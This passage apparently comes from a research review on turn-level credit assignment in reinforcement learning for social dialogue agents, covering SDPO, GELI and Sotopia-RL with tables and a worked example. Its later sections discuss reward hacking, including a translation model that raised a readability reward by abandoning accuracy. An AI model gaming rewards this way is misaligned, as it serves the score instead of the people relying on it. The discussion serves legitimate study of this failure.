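The segments have equal lengths because, in the theory behind the loss, each remark's reward includes an unknown constant. Subtracting one segment's total from the other's removes these constants only if both segments contain the same number of the agent's remarks. An extra remark leaves a constant that nobody can compute. In practice, training also collapsed when the worse and better segments had three turns and one turn, respectively, or five and three. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that, when segments are cut to equal length, the worse one may contain harmless remarks or end before a later mistake.

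### What the segments gained

The procedure produced 1,019 pairs. The table shows the average goal score over all 90 SOTOPIA scenarios. ETO is an earlier method that applies DPO to whole conversations.

| Training after imitation of GPT-4-turbo | Self-play | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| One turn (DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Segments of three turns | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| Segments of five turns | 8.34 | 8.09 |
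| Length chosen by GPT-4o (SDPO) | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| Whole conversations (ETO) | 8.29 | 8.02 |

Most of the gain came from training on two of the agent's remarks instead of one. The evidence for letting GPT-4o choose the segment length is weaker. It chose three turns in 89 percent of the pairs, and its choices raised the score by 0.16 in self-play but only 0.03 with GPT-4o as the partner. Each score comes from a single test.

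On the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the goal score was 5.71 after imitation alone, 6.37 with DPO, 6.47 with ETO and 6.69 with SDPO. On the same scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, which had not been a partner in training, the score was 4.43 after imitation alone, 5.18 with DPO and 5.20 with both ETO and SDPO. All three methods still improved on imitation, but segments no longer had an advantage over other units.

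Two further comparisons suggest that locating the fault helps more than finding the highest-scoring conversation. Restarting from the first turn gave a higher best score after five attempts than restarting at the fault (8.78 against 8.62), but training on those whole conversations produced a weaker agent. When the agent only imitated the repaired conversations, without seeing the worse versions, its score with GPT-4o rose only from 7.53 to 7.65 and its self-play score fell slightly.

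The trained agent also talked more, using about 535 words per conversation instead of 378. Kong and colleagues reran the test with a limit of ten turns, and the agent still did better than those trained on whole conversations.

A bigger concern is SDPO's reliance on GPT-4o, which acted as a partner, found the faults, chose the segments and judged the results. Three of the authors checked its choices on 40 pairs. On average, they considered 27 of the fault locations correct, 11 ambiguous and 2 wrong. The paper reports no human ratings of the trained agent's conversations. Wang and colleagues later reran SDPO for SocialRL, with a different base model and test. The SDPO-trained model reached the goal in 43.9 percent of conversations, compared with 42.3 percent for the untrained model and 47.4 percent for behaviour cloning.

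### A question that pays off three turns later

In Ana's conversation about the cleaning shift, she speaks in turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. In turn 3 she asks which days her flatmate is free, in turn 5 she proposes the swap, and in turn 6 he accepts. The benefit of her question therefore comes three turns later.

SDPO can handle this delay if GPT-4o correctly identifies the faulty turn. Suppose Ana instead demands in turn 3 that he take Saturday, and he refuses. GPT-4o identifies the demand as the error, and the agent retries the conversation from that turn five times. In the best attempt, it asks about his free days and then offers a swap. The question gets credit for his agreement because each attempt runs to the end before the judge scores it. A three-turn segment contains both the question and the swap, so the agent learns them together, whereas DPO on single turns would teach it only the question.

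The exam question in turn 1 belongs to the history that both versions share, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. This improves on equal credit, which penalized the same question in conversation B for a later demand. But the agent learns nothing about the value of asking about the exam unless GPT-4o identifies turn 1 as the fault in some other conversation.

Within a segment, SDPO doesn't separate the remarks that helped from those that didn't. If Ana had mentioned the weather in turn 3 and then offered the swap, the remark about the weather would get as much credit as the offer. SDPO can also reward luck, because the flatmate's replies vary between attempts and the best of five may just be the one in which he was agreeable.

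The delay is a bigger problem for GELI. Its rating would measure how the flatmate felt, not whether Ana got her shift covered, so the conversation might score higher if she politely gave up. Even if the rating did measure her goal, his face might stay neutral while he thought about his free days and brighten only when she thanked him, in which case the facial signal would reward the thanks.

Return decomposition can in principle credit the earlier question, since conversations that contain it would tend to have better ratings. But the reward model reads the whole history, so it could fit the ratings equally well by giving a high reward to a swap that follows the question and nothing to the question itself. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 on one reply at a time, so with those rewards it would never learn to ask the question.

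### What a listener reveals

GELI's advantage is that its evidence comes from the person the remark affected. A judge reading Ana's transcript has to guess whether the exam question pleased her flatmate or made him more anxious, but his face might show which.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* shows that a transcript can omit information that affects a turn's score. The study used o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to divide session ratings among the turns. One version read only the transcript, and the other also received descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze, nods and expressions. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. The transcript-only version scored this about neutral or slightly positive, as an expression of interest. The version with the descriptions gave it a clearly negative score, perhaps because the listener seemed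 uncomfortable.

GELI also scored the college question as neutral or slightly positive, despite its training on faces. After training, its reward model takes only words as input, so it can predict how listeners usually react to a question but not how this listener reacted. Over the test conversations, it still distinguished happily received remarks from others better than the reward models trained on o3-mini's splits. The difference in reward between the two kinds of remark was 0.063 for GELI, 0.012 for the o3-mini version with the extra descriptions and −0.001 for the version with the transcript alone. GELI had the advantage of training directly on the facial labels, but the last figure suggests that o3-mini couldn't work out from the words who had smiled.

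It is less clear that learning from listeners' reactions produces better agents. On CANDOR, people said they would talk again to GELI in 23.3 percent of cases, to the version with descriptions in 21.3 percent and to the transcript-only version in 20.0 percent. On a set of emotional support conversations, the version with descriptions got 39.9 percent, while GELI and the transcript-only version both got 31.1 percent. Smiles are also an imperfect target, because people smile out of politeness, and someone describing a bereavement may value a reply without looking happy. An agent that learns to make people smile could avoid painful subjects that they need to discuss.

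SOTOPIA offers no such facial signals because the partner is a language model. For Sotopia-RL, Yu and colleagues had a language model read the whole conversation and then divide the credit among the utterances. In one variant they tested, the shares had to add up to the episode's score, as in return decomposition.

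## Sotopia-RL: scoring each utterance with hindsight

SDPO improves an agent by replaying parts of its conversations, so every correction requires several new conversations and a judge's score for each. Sotopia-RL, by Yu and colleagues, needs no replays. A language model reads each finished conversation and rates how much every remark mattered to the result. A second model learns to predict these ratings from the conversation up to that point, and the agent trains on the predictions.

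### From a finished conversation to a reward for the next remark

The training conversations cover 100 scenarios from SOTOPIA-π. The agent and the reward model both start out as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters, and the judge gives each episode a score $G$.
2. GPT-4o reads the whole episode and rates the importance of each utterance by one of the characters. The rating and the episode's score together give the utterance a label.
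3. The reward model learns to predict the labels.
4. The agent learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations (behaviour cloning).
5. The agent improves through GRPO, with the reward model supplying the scores.

The label is the product of the episode's score and the importance $A$ of the utterance $a_t$ within the complete episode $\tau$:

$$r_t = G \times A(a_t, \tau)$$

Importance runs from 0 to 1, so no remark can earn more than the episode's score. The reward model sees less than GPT-4o did. It reads the conversation so far, $h_t$, and the utterance itself, and training minimises the squared error of its prediction:

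$$L = \big(\hat r_\phi(h_t, a_t) - r_t\big)^2$$

When GPT-4o rated Ana's offer to swap shifts, it could see that her flatmate accepted. The reward model has to predict that rating before he answers. With a squared error, its best prediction is the average label of similar remarks in similar situations.

During GRPO training, the agent receives an unfinished conversation and writes 16 versions of the next remark. The reward model scores all 16, and GRPO compares them as a group. The agent then moves on to another unfinished conversation. Yu and colleagues call the method single-turn because no partner answers the new remarks.

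Yu and colleagues' published code prepares these starting points from the stored conversations that GPT-4o labelled, although one line of their instructions refers to conversations by the imitation model. If the stored conversations are the source, the agent practises on situations that a stronger model created and seldom has to recover from its own mistakes.

The method takes little compute by the standards of the field. On Nvidia A100 chips, imitation learning took about one hour on one chip, the reward model took five hours on four, and GRPO took a day on eight, or 213 chip-hours in all.

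### What GPT-4o is asked to rate

The prompt for step 2 contains one character's goal and background, the whole conversation and a single dimension to consider, such as goal completion. GPT-4o gives an utterance 0 if it had no impact on the result, 1 or 2 for a moderate impact and 3 for a significant one, although a note at the end of the prompt allows anything from 0 to 10, which doesn't match this scale. GPT-4o must take the partner's responses into account and rate how critical the utterance was, regardless of its quality.

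For goal completion, the prompt adds rules that override the general ones:

- The highest rating goes to the utterance most relevant to the goal, and normally to only one.
- An utterance gets a lower rating if the partner responded to it neutrally or negatively.
- Once the character has achieved the goal, nothing it says can get more than 1.

These rules leave it unclear how to rate a harmful remark. In conversation B, Ana made a flat demand and the episode scored 4. The general instructions suggest rating the demand 3 because it decided the outcome, which makes its label 4, the highest in the conversation. The rules for the goal suggest a low rating because the flatmate reacted badly. Either way, the label can't fall below zero, so an insult that ruins the conversation and a harmless comment about the weather may both get 0.

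GRPO partly compensates for this because it uses only the differences between rewards within a group. Suppose half of the 16 remarks propose swaps and have a predicted reward of 8, and the other half are flat demands with a predicted reward of 4. The average is 6, so training discourages the demands even though their reward is positive. But if the reward model predicts 0 for both the insult and the remark about the weather, GRPO won't favor one over the other.

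Other methods allow negative credit. Zhang describes one from March 2026, C3, which estimates what the conversation would have scored with a fixed default in place of a turn, then subtracts that estimate from the actual score. If conversation B scored 4 but would have scored 7 with a neutral remark in place of the demand, the demand gets 4 − 7 = −3.

### Four ways to divide a score of 9

Yu and colleagues call their rule direct attribution and compare it with three others. The table applies all four rules to Ana's successful conversation, assuming GPT-4o gives her remarks ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 0.

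| Rule | Asks about exam | Asks about free days | Proposes swap | Thanks him | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Scaled | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Singular | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Uniform | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 |

Direct attribution divides each rating by 3 and multiplies it by the episode's score. The scaled rule divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings, which is 6 here, so that the labels add up to the episode's score of 9, as in return decomposition. For the singular rule, GPT-4o picks the most critical utterance, which gets the whole score. The uniform rule doesn't use the ratings.

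Yu and colleagues define the uniform rule in two ways. In the main text, every remark gets the full score, as in the table. In the appendix, they divide the score by the number of remarks the character makes, which would give each of Ana's remarks 2.25. Dividing makes the labels depend on the length of the conversation. If Ana had needed eight remarks to reach the same result, each would get only 1.125, and a reward model trained on such labels would favour remarks typical of short conversations.

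The next table shows goal scores for agents trained with each rule. GPT-4o judged, the imitation model played the partner, and all four rules used only the goal dimension. The last column comes from a different test without reinforcement learning, in which the imitation model wrote several candidates for each remark and the reward model picked one.

| Labels | SOTOPIA-hard | SOTOPIA-all | SOTOPIA-hard, picking the best candidate |
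|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 7.80 | 6.76 |
| Uniform | 5.61 | 6.76 | 6.79 |
| Singular | 6.64 | 7.72 | 7.07 |
| Scaled | 6.74 | 7.97 | 7.20 |
| Direct | 7.21 | 8.11 | 6.97 |

On the hard scenarios, direct attribution was the only rule that improved on imitation, and training on uniform labels made the agent more than a point worse. Direct labels did much better than uniform labels in both sets of scenarios, which is good evidence that scoring remarks differently from one another helped in this pipeline.

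It is less obvious why uniform labels did so badly. With enough conversations they should work, because the reward model would learn to predict the average final score after each kind of remark, which is the right basis for choosing among 16 alternatives. But with only 100 scenarios, the reward model can probably fit the labels fairly well from the scenario and the mood of the conversation, with little regard to the latest remark. Its scores for the 16 alternatives would then be almost the same, and GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would magnify the remaining noise. This explanation fits the candidate-picking test, where the uniform reward model gained just 0.03 over imitation.

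Direct labels may work better than scaled ones because the scaled divisor, the sum of the ratings, depends on later remarks. If Ana had gone on to make two more remarks rated 3, the sum would have been 12 and her swap would have earned 2.25 instead of 4.5. Under the direct rule, it gets 9 either way. The reward model's input doesn't include those later remarks, so the difference acts as noise in the scaled labels. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of direct labels to fewer constraints, which let GPT-4o rate more freely. That explanation is less likely because, by their own formula, both kinds of label use the same ratings and only divide them differently.

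Even so, the evidence for direct over scaled labels is weak. Direct labels led by 0.47 on the hard scenarios but only 0.14 on the full set, and when the reward models were used only to pick among candidates, the scaled one did better by 0.23.

### How much it helps to know the ending

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues tested the effect of hindsight. A language model labelled each utterance either during the conversation, using only the preceding turns, or afterwards, using the whole conversation. The reward models and agents then went through the same training in both cases. These runs combined three dimensions (goal, relationship and knowledge), which is why the best score is higher than for the goal alone.

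| Training | GOAL on SOTOPIA-hard | Average of all seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 | 3.16 |
| Labels from the preceding turns | 6.69 | 3.15 |
| Labels from the finished episode | 7.81 | 3.80 |

The paper's clearest result is that reinforcement learning brought no improvement when utterances were scored without hindsight. The reward model has to make its predictions without hindsight in both cases, but it learns from different scores. Scores given with hindsight reflect how the conversation turned out, while scores given without it are guesses about how it would turn out. Only the first kind can correct a common misconception about what an utterance will lead to.

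Reading to the end shows the labelling model both how the partner reacted to each remark and whether the character got what it wanted. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Testing a labelling model that can read only one reply past each remark would show whether effects several turns later matter much in these scenarios.

Hindsight may also explain how the agent could outscore its teacher, GPT-4o. On the hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained agent scored 7.17 and GPT-4o scored 6.97. Yu and colleagues take this as proof that the method goes beyond distillation (copying a stronger model), since a copy could at best equal the original. That claim is a little too strong, because a model that imitates only its teacher's best conversations can beat the teacher's average. But the labels do draw on the rest of the conversation, which GPT-4o didn't have when it was speaking.

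The trained agent's lead over GPT-4o is also small. With GPT-4o as its partner, the agent scored 7.17 in one test and 7.39 in a separate comparison of partners in the same paper, a difference slightly larger than the lead. GPT-4o wrote the example conversations and the labels, and it also judged the tests.

### Do other models and people agree with the ratings?

The labels don't seem to depend on GPT-4o in particular. When Yu and colleagues had weaker models label the same utterances, the correlations between the models' labels were above 0.7.

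They also asked four people to label every utterance in 20 episodes. GPT-4o's labels correlated with theirs at 0.64, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.77, an average of 0.71. The correlations between the people's own labels were higher, ranging from 0.72 to 0.93 and averaging 0.82. GPT-4o is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader, though a second human would be somewhat better. The sample is small, however, and Yu and colleagues had already refined the prompt against earlier human annotations.

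They argue that such agreement isn't strictly necessary, since the labels are an intermediate product and the goal is a better trained agent. This is a fair defence of the training method, but it wouldn't support a claim that the labels measure what each utterance caused.

The people saw only the transcript, as GPT-4o did, and may share its mistakes. Anyone who reads that Ana asked about the exam and that her flatmate later agreed to swap is likely to infer that the question helped persuade him, even if he would have agreed anyway. Zhang recommends calling such ratings proxy estimates until someone has calibrated them against replays. In SOTOPIA, researchers could take a few hundred labelled utterances, replace each with an alternative, play the conversations to the end several times and check whether the highly rated utterances made the largest difference.

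### What the labelling model cannot see

In the paper's August 2025 abstract, Yu and colleagues presented partial observability as one of two obstacles to reinforcement learning in conversation, and said that assigning credit to individual utterances mitigates it. They removed this from the revised abstract, which accompanied the paper at NeurIPS, and wrote instead that the quality of an utterance isn't strictly related to final success. They still mentioned partial observability in the revised conclusion, but there they said it makes learning less sample-efficient, meaning that the agent needs more conversations to learn the same thing. Finer rewards are supposed to reduce that number.

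The revised wording is easier to defend because the labelling prompt doesn't directly show GPT-4o what was hidden. The prompt includes the goal and background of the character being evaluated but omits the partner's goal. GPT-4o has an advantage over the agent only where later turns reveal something.

When Mia suggested sharing the blanket on the camping trip, William said he wasn't comfortable being so close to her. A labeller that reads Mia's goal and the transcript may rate her suggestion low for being clumsy. But William's discomfort could have been an excuse, in which case gentler wording wouldn't have helped. Reading to the end might correct the rating, but only if William later admits that he simply wanted the blanket.

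Researchers who run a simulation could easily give the labeller the missing goal, since they wrote it. *CriticSearch* (2025) does something similar to train search agents. A fixed language model receives the complete record of a search along with the correct answer, which the agent doesn't have while searching, and marks each search step as good or bad. A labeller given William's goal would have the same kind of advantage.

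More accurate labels still wouldn't let the agent see what is hidden, because it learns from the reward model's predictions, not directly from the labels. Ana's proposal led to a score of 9 with the relaxed flatmate and 3 with the resentful one, although both had said the same words. If GPT-4o rates the proposal 3 out of 3 both times, those scores become the labels for two identical texts. The reward model then learns to predict their average, 6, which loses what hindsight revealed about each flatmate.

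The labels do help when the hidden fact shows up in the conversation. If the resentful flatmate mentions that he also covered for her last month, the two texts differ, and the reward model can learn that proposals after such a comment tend to fail and that an apology does better. The agent then learns to react to clues, which is a good part of social skill, but it gets much less encouragement to look for them. A question such as "Are you still annoyed about last time?" gets a high label when the answer changes what Ana does next. If he says no and she carries on as planned, the labeller will probably see no impact and give the question 0, although asking was equally sensible in both cases.

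The comparison of attribution rules doesn't directly show whether finer rewards reduce the number of conversations an agent needs, because it measures the agents' performance after training on only one set of conversations. Training agents under the uniform and direct rules on sets of different sizes would show whether uniform labels catch up with more data, as the theory suggests they should.

### A question that earns less than a proposal

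Because GPT-4o scores utterances with hindsight, it can give a 2 to Ana's question about free days, which made the swap possible. The agent's reward is the reward model's prediction for the utterance it has just written, not GPT-4o's label. The reward therefore reflects the question's delayed benefit only if the reward model has learned that similar questions tend to help later.

Even a perfect reward model may not lead the agent to ask the question. Consider the moment after the flatmate has told Ana about his exam. In conversation A, she then asked which days he was free, proposed a swap and ended with a 9. In conversation C, she proposed the swap straight away and ended with an 8. If GPT-4o rates the question 2 and the proposal 3 in either conversation, the labels at this point are:

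- for the question in A, 9 × 2/3 = 6
- for the immediate proposal in C, 8 × 3/3 = 8

GRPO compares alternative remarks at the same point in the conversation, so it trains the agent to favour the immediate proposal, even though that leads to the worse result. The uniform rule would have ranked the two remarks correctly, giving the proposal 8 and the other remark 9.

The problem arises because single-turn training counts only the label of the current remark. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add later rewards, so the question in A would score 6 + 9 + 0 = 15, against 8 for the immediate proposal. But that sum grows with every additional positively labeled remark, which encourages the agent to prolong conversations.

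*SAVOIR* raises a related objection, that Sotopia-RL credits a remark for its contribution to the outcome that occurred, not for the good outcomes it made possible. The objection applies fully to the individual labels but only partly to the method, because the reward model averages over many episodes, which smooths out lucky and unlucky endings. But averaging can't correct the ranking in Ana's case, because the reward model would be averaging the importance of remarks, weighted by success, rather than the success expected after them.

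How often this happens in SOTOPIA is unknown. It can happen only when the agent could make either a preparatory remark or a decisive one at the same point, and many early proposals fail, which lowers their labels. The agents that Yu and colleagues trained don't seem to have become hasty. Those trained with direct labels for the goal alone averaged 19.4 turns per conversation, compared with 14.4 for the imitation model. The longer conversations may contain more useful questions or simply more talk.

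*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) later applied hindsight to agents that carry out long tasks. The language model itself acts as the critic, evaluating earlier actions in light of a successful outcome. These evaluations refine an estimate of each action's long-term value. Unlike the label for Ana's question, this estimate includes what an action makes possible later.

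## Sotopia-RL: whether several reward dimensions reduce reward hacking

The labels described so far measure how much each remark contributed to the speaker's goal. The full version of Sotopia-RL also rewards remarks that help the relationship or bring in new knowledge, which raised the goal score on the hard scenarios from 7.21 to 7.81. Yu and colleagues argue that the extra dimensions reduce reward hacking. Their tests with different partners support this claim, but their human ratings don't clearly support it. The agents trained on all three dimensions also became worse at keeping secrets, which none of the rewards covered.

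### Three labels, one reward

For each dimension, GPT-4o scores the episode and rates the importance of each utterance, and the product of the two is the label, as before. Yu and colleagues then rescale the labels on each dimension to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset, and average them:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\gamma_d\,\frac{r_{t,d}-\min_d}{\max_d-\min_d}$$

Here $N$ is the number of dimensions, $r_{t,d}$ is the label of utterance $t$ on dimension $d$, and $\gamma_d$ is a weight, which is 1 for all three dimensions in the standard version. Sotopia-RL includes the relationship and knowledge dimensions because both help the goal indirectly, and it considers most of SOTOPIA's other dimensions too specific to particular tasks.

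Suppose Ana's successful conversation scores 9 for the goal, 3 for the relationship and 6 for knowledge. Labels in the dataset run from 0 to 10 for the goal and knowledge, and from −5 to 5 for the relationship.

| Remark | Goal label | Relationship label | Knowledge label | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about exam | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Asks about free days | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Proposes swap | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
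| Thanks him | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

The proposal's relationship label of 2 becomes (2 + 5)/10 = 0.7, so its combined reward is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.53. On the goal alone, the proposal scored 9 and the question about free days scored 6. The question now has the higher combined reward, because finding out his free days counts as knowledge. A knowledge reward could therefore correct the tendency to favour an immediate proposal over a useful question, but it would also reward questions whose answers made no difference.

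Rescaling doesn't give the dimensions equal influence, because it depends only on the lowest and highest labels. If goal labels are spread between 0 and 10 but nearly all relationship labels lie between 0 and 2, the rescaled goal labels will be spread about five times as widely as the relationship labels.

The relationship label can even have the wrong sign. Under the general instructions, GPT-4o rates how important a remark was, but the description of this dimension associates high scores with improvement and low scores with harm. If a conversation damages the relationship and scores −3, GPT-4o may follow the description and rate an insult 0 and a kind remark 3. Scaling the conversation's score by these ratings then gives the insult a label of 0 and the kind remark a label of −3. Such cases are probably rare in the training data, since GPT-4o's conversations with itself are mostly friendly.

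### When averaging resists hacking

Yu and colleagues worry that a reward model trained on one quality will learn features of the text that just happen to accompany high scores. Relationship and knowledge labels are meant to make this less likely.

The statistical argument for averaging is that independent errors partly cancel. If GPT-4o's errors on the three dimensions were unrelated and equally large, the average would have a third of the error variance of a single dimension. Exploiting an error in only one dimension would also raise the reward by only a third as much. For example, if a cheerful closing line wrongly adds a point to the goal label, the combined reward rises by 0.03 instead of 0.1.

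Theory and experiments on reward ensembles, which average several estimates of the same quality, support this only when the estimates' errors are independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an average of $n$ unbiased rewards falls short of the best achievable result by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the rewards share a bias, training converges on the biased reward instead. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced hacking compared with single models but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar mistakes.

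In Sotopia-RL, the risk of shared errors is high because GPT-4o produces all three labels from the same transcript. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, where the bias can include a preference for long or flattering answers. If long remarks gain a point on all three dimensions, the average of the three scores also rises by a full point.

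Averaging the dimensions can even increase the influence of a bias they share. Suppose the true differences between remarks have a variance of 1 on each dimension and are uncorrelated across dimensions, while the shared bias has a variance of 0.25. On one dimension, the bias accounts for 20 percent of the variance of the scores. In the average of three, the true differences partly cancel and their variance falls to 0.33, but the variance of the bias stays at 0.25, so the bias accounts for 43 percent. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales up the true differences and the bias by the same factor.

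Human raters show a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores on separate qualities, and language models do too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in essay scoring as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores on different traits after controlling for the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. These values depend heavily on the calibration and can't be carried over to SOTOPIA, but they show that the choice of judge matters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time to limit the effect. Yu and colleagues also have GPT-4o rate the importance of utterances on one dimension at a time. This should help, although a remark that makes a good overall impression may still score well on every dimension.

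Using several reward dimensions more directly discourages an agent from neglecting qualities that a single score would leave out. For example, a relationship score lowers the reward for Ana's threat over the unpaid bill, even if the threat works. This benefit doesn't require the dimensions' errors to be independent, but it covers only the qualities that researchers choose to score.

### Several rewards inside GRPO

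Research outside dialogue has found that GRPO can neglect some rewards even when all of them are accurate. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that when GRPO sums rewards and then normalises the total, the reward that varies most dominates. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training.

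In one experiment, a model learned to translate English into readable Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7 percent before training to 68.7 percent. Having two rewards therefore didn't prevent hacking by itself, since the model sacrificed the accuracy reward to raise the readability reward. MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward within the group before adding them, cut the share to 5.6 percent. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability reward also worked, reducing the share to 1.2 percent with ordinary GRPO.

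Sotopia-RL is partly protected against this because it rescales the dimensions before training. Ichihara and colleagues tested a similar approach in translation into Japanese, using means and standard deviations from an earlier dataset. It avoided reward hacking about as well as normalising within each group did, but they warn that fixed statistics can become unsuitable when the data change. Sotopia-RL also rescales by the minimum and maximum rather than the standard deviation, so some dimensions could still have more influence than others.

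Adding rewards before normalising them also discards information. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of two answers scored on two yes-or-no qualities. If one answer has neither quality, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other answer has one quality or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, like MO-GRPO, then rescales the sum over the whole training batch. The answer with both qualities now gets +1.41. On a test of calling software tools, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent.

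*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward but changes what GRPO divides it by. The usual divisor depends on the covariances of all the rewards, so one reward on a large scale can determine it almost alone. In the paper's example, a single reward supplies 91 percent of the total. Replacing covariances with correlations removes the effect of scale. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass rate on four coding benchmarks from 47.3 percent with GRPO to 51.5 percent. The method changes the size of each learning step without changing which answers in a group do better than others.

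None of these changes removes an error that all the rewards share. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that adding normalised rewards counts their common variation once for each reward. In their experiment with three rewards, this overlap accounted for 49 percent of the variance of the sum. Removing the correlations before adding raised the training reward with three or four rewards, but did not raise accuracy on new examples. The correction can also penalise a reward that training is meant to increase. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the lower-weighted reward once the correlation between the two exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment, a reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 for this reason.

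Applying any of these methods to Sotopia-RL would require changing the reward model. It learns only the combined label, so GRPO receives one number for each remark and can't normalise the dimensions separately. A reward model with three outputs would make separate normalisation possible.

### Which rewards raised the goal score

The next table shows scores on the hard scenarios, with the imitation model as partner and GPT-4o as judge. In the rows with unequal weights, the named dimension counts double, assuming Yu and colleagues list the weights in the same order as the dimensions.

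| Reward | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 3.16 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 3.49 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | 3.60 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 | 3.61 |
| Believability | 6.93 | 2.66 | 4.56 | 3.37 |
| All but believability, equal weights | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | 3.80 |
| The same, goal doubled | 7.05 | 2.43 | 4.98 | 3.31 |
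| The same, knowledge doubled | 7.41 | 3.06 | 5.19 | 3.60 |
| The same, relationship doubled | 7.27 | 3.00 | 5.95 | 3.67 |
| All four, equal weights | 6.30 | 2.16 | 4.50 | 3.18 |

Training on the relationship score alone raised the goal score as much as training on the goal score did, and slightly more over all 90 scenarios (8.33 against 8.11). This may be because good relationships help people get what they want, and many SOTOPIA scenarios reward cooperation. But the same pattern would appear if a high score from GPT-4o on one dimension raised its scores on the others, or if the agent learned a habit, such as writing longer remarks, that GPT-4o scores highly on every dimension.

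The combined reward's 0.60-point lead over the goal-only reward depends on equal weights. The three weightings that doubled one dimension gave goal scores between 7.05 and 7.41. These are 0.40 to 0.76 points lower than with equal weights, a drop roughly as large as the gain from the extra dimensions. The average over all four weightings is 7.39, only 0.18 above the goal-only agent. Yu and colleagues chose a simple average to give each dimension equal importance, and note that a finer search for weights would take a lot of computation. In their appendix, they report that changing the weights "consistently hurts performance".

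Giving a dimension more weight also did not raise its score. Doubling the goal weight produced the lowest goal score of the four weightings, and doubling the relationship or knowledge weight produced a lower score on that dimension than equal weights did. When Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems briefly, cutting the weight of the brevity reward to 0.75 or 0.5 similarly had little effect, because brevity was much easier to achieve than correctness. A similar difference in difficulty may explain the results here, but so could chance differences between training runs. Repeating each weighting with several random seeds would show how much of the 0.60 remains.

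Adding believability lowered the goal score below that of imitation alone. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability has little to do with the goal and misdirects the reward model. Another likely reason is that nearly every conversation scores about 9 for believability, so the labels vary almost entirely with GPT-4o's ratings of which remarks mattered. Neither explanation fits easily with the goal score of 6.93 when believability is the only reward.

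It is also unclear why three dimensions did better than one. Averaging them produces finer labels, so Yu and colleagues tested whether a finer scale alone would help. When GPT-4o rated contributions to the goal on a 10-point scale instead of a 3-point one, the goal score fell from 6.74 to 6.44. This rules out a benefit from a finer scale, but not from averaging out random errors in GPT-4o's ratings. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4o rate each remark's contribution to the goal three times and training on the average. If the goal score then reached about 7.8, the relationship and knowledge labels would have helped mainly as extra measurements.

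### The agent with other partners

Yu and colleagues paired the agent with five models in the hard scenarios to test whether it had learned to exploit one partner. GPT-4o was always the judge.

| Partner | Imitation only | Goal reward | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
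| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The agent trained on three rewards beat the imitation model with every partner, whereas the agent trained on the goal reward alone did worse than the imitation model with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. This is the best evidence for using several dimensions, since some of what the goal-only agent learned evidently didn't transfer to those partners.

The gains still vary widely by partner. Training with three rewards added 1.48 points over imitation when the partner was GPT-4o, which wrote the training conversations, but only 0.17 when it was Claude. With Claude, the average of all seven dimensions fell from 3.35 to 3.24. The agent may have partly learned what works on models that talk like GPT-4o. All five partners are language models, which tend to be polite and willing to compromise, so the test can't show how the agent would do with a stubborn or distracted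 person.

### Five judges agree, but people see less improvement

The corresponding test for judges used five language models to score the agents and kept the imitation model as the partner. The human ratings come from a smaller study.

| Judge | Goal reward | Three rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
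| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
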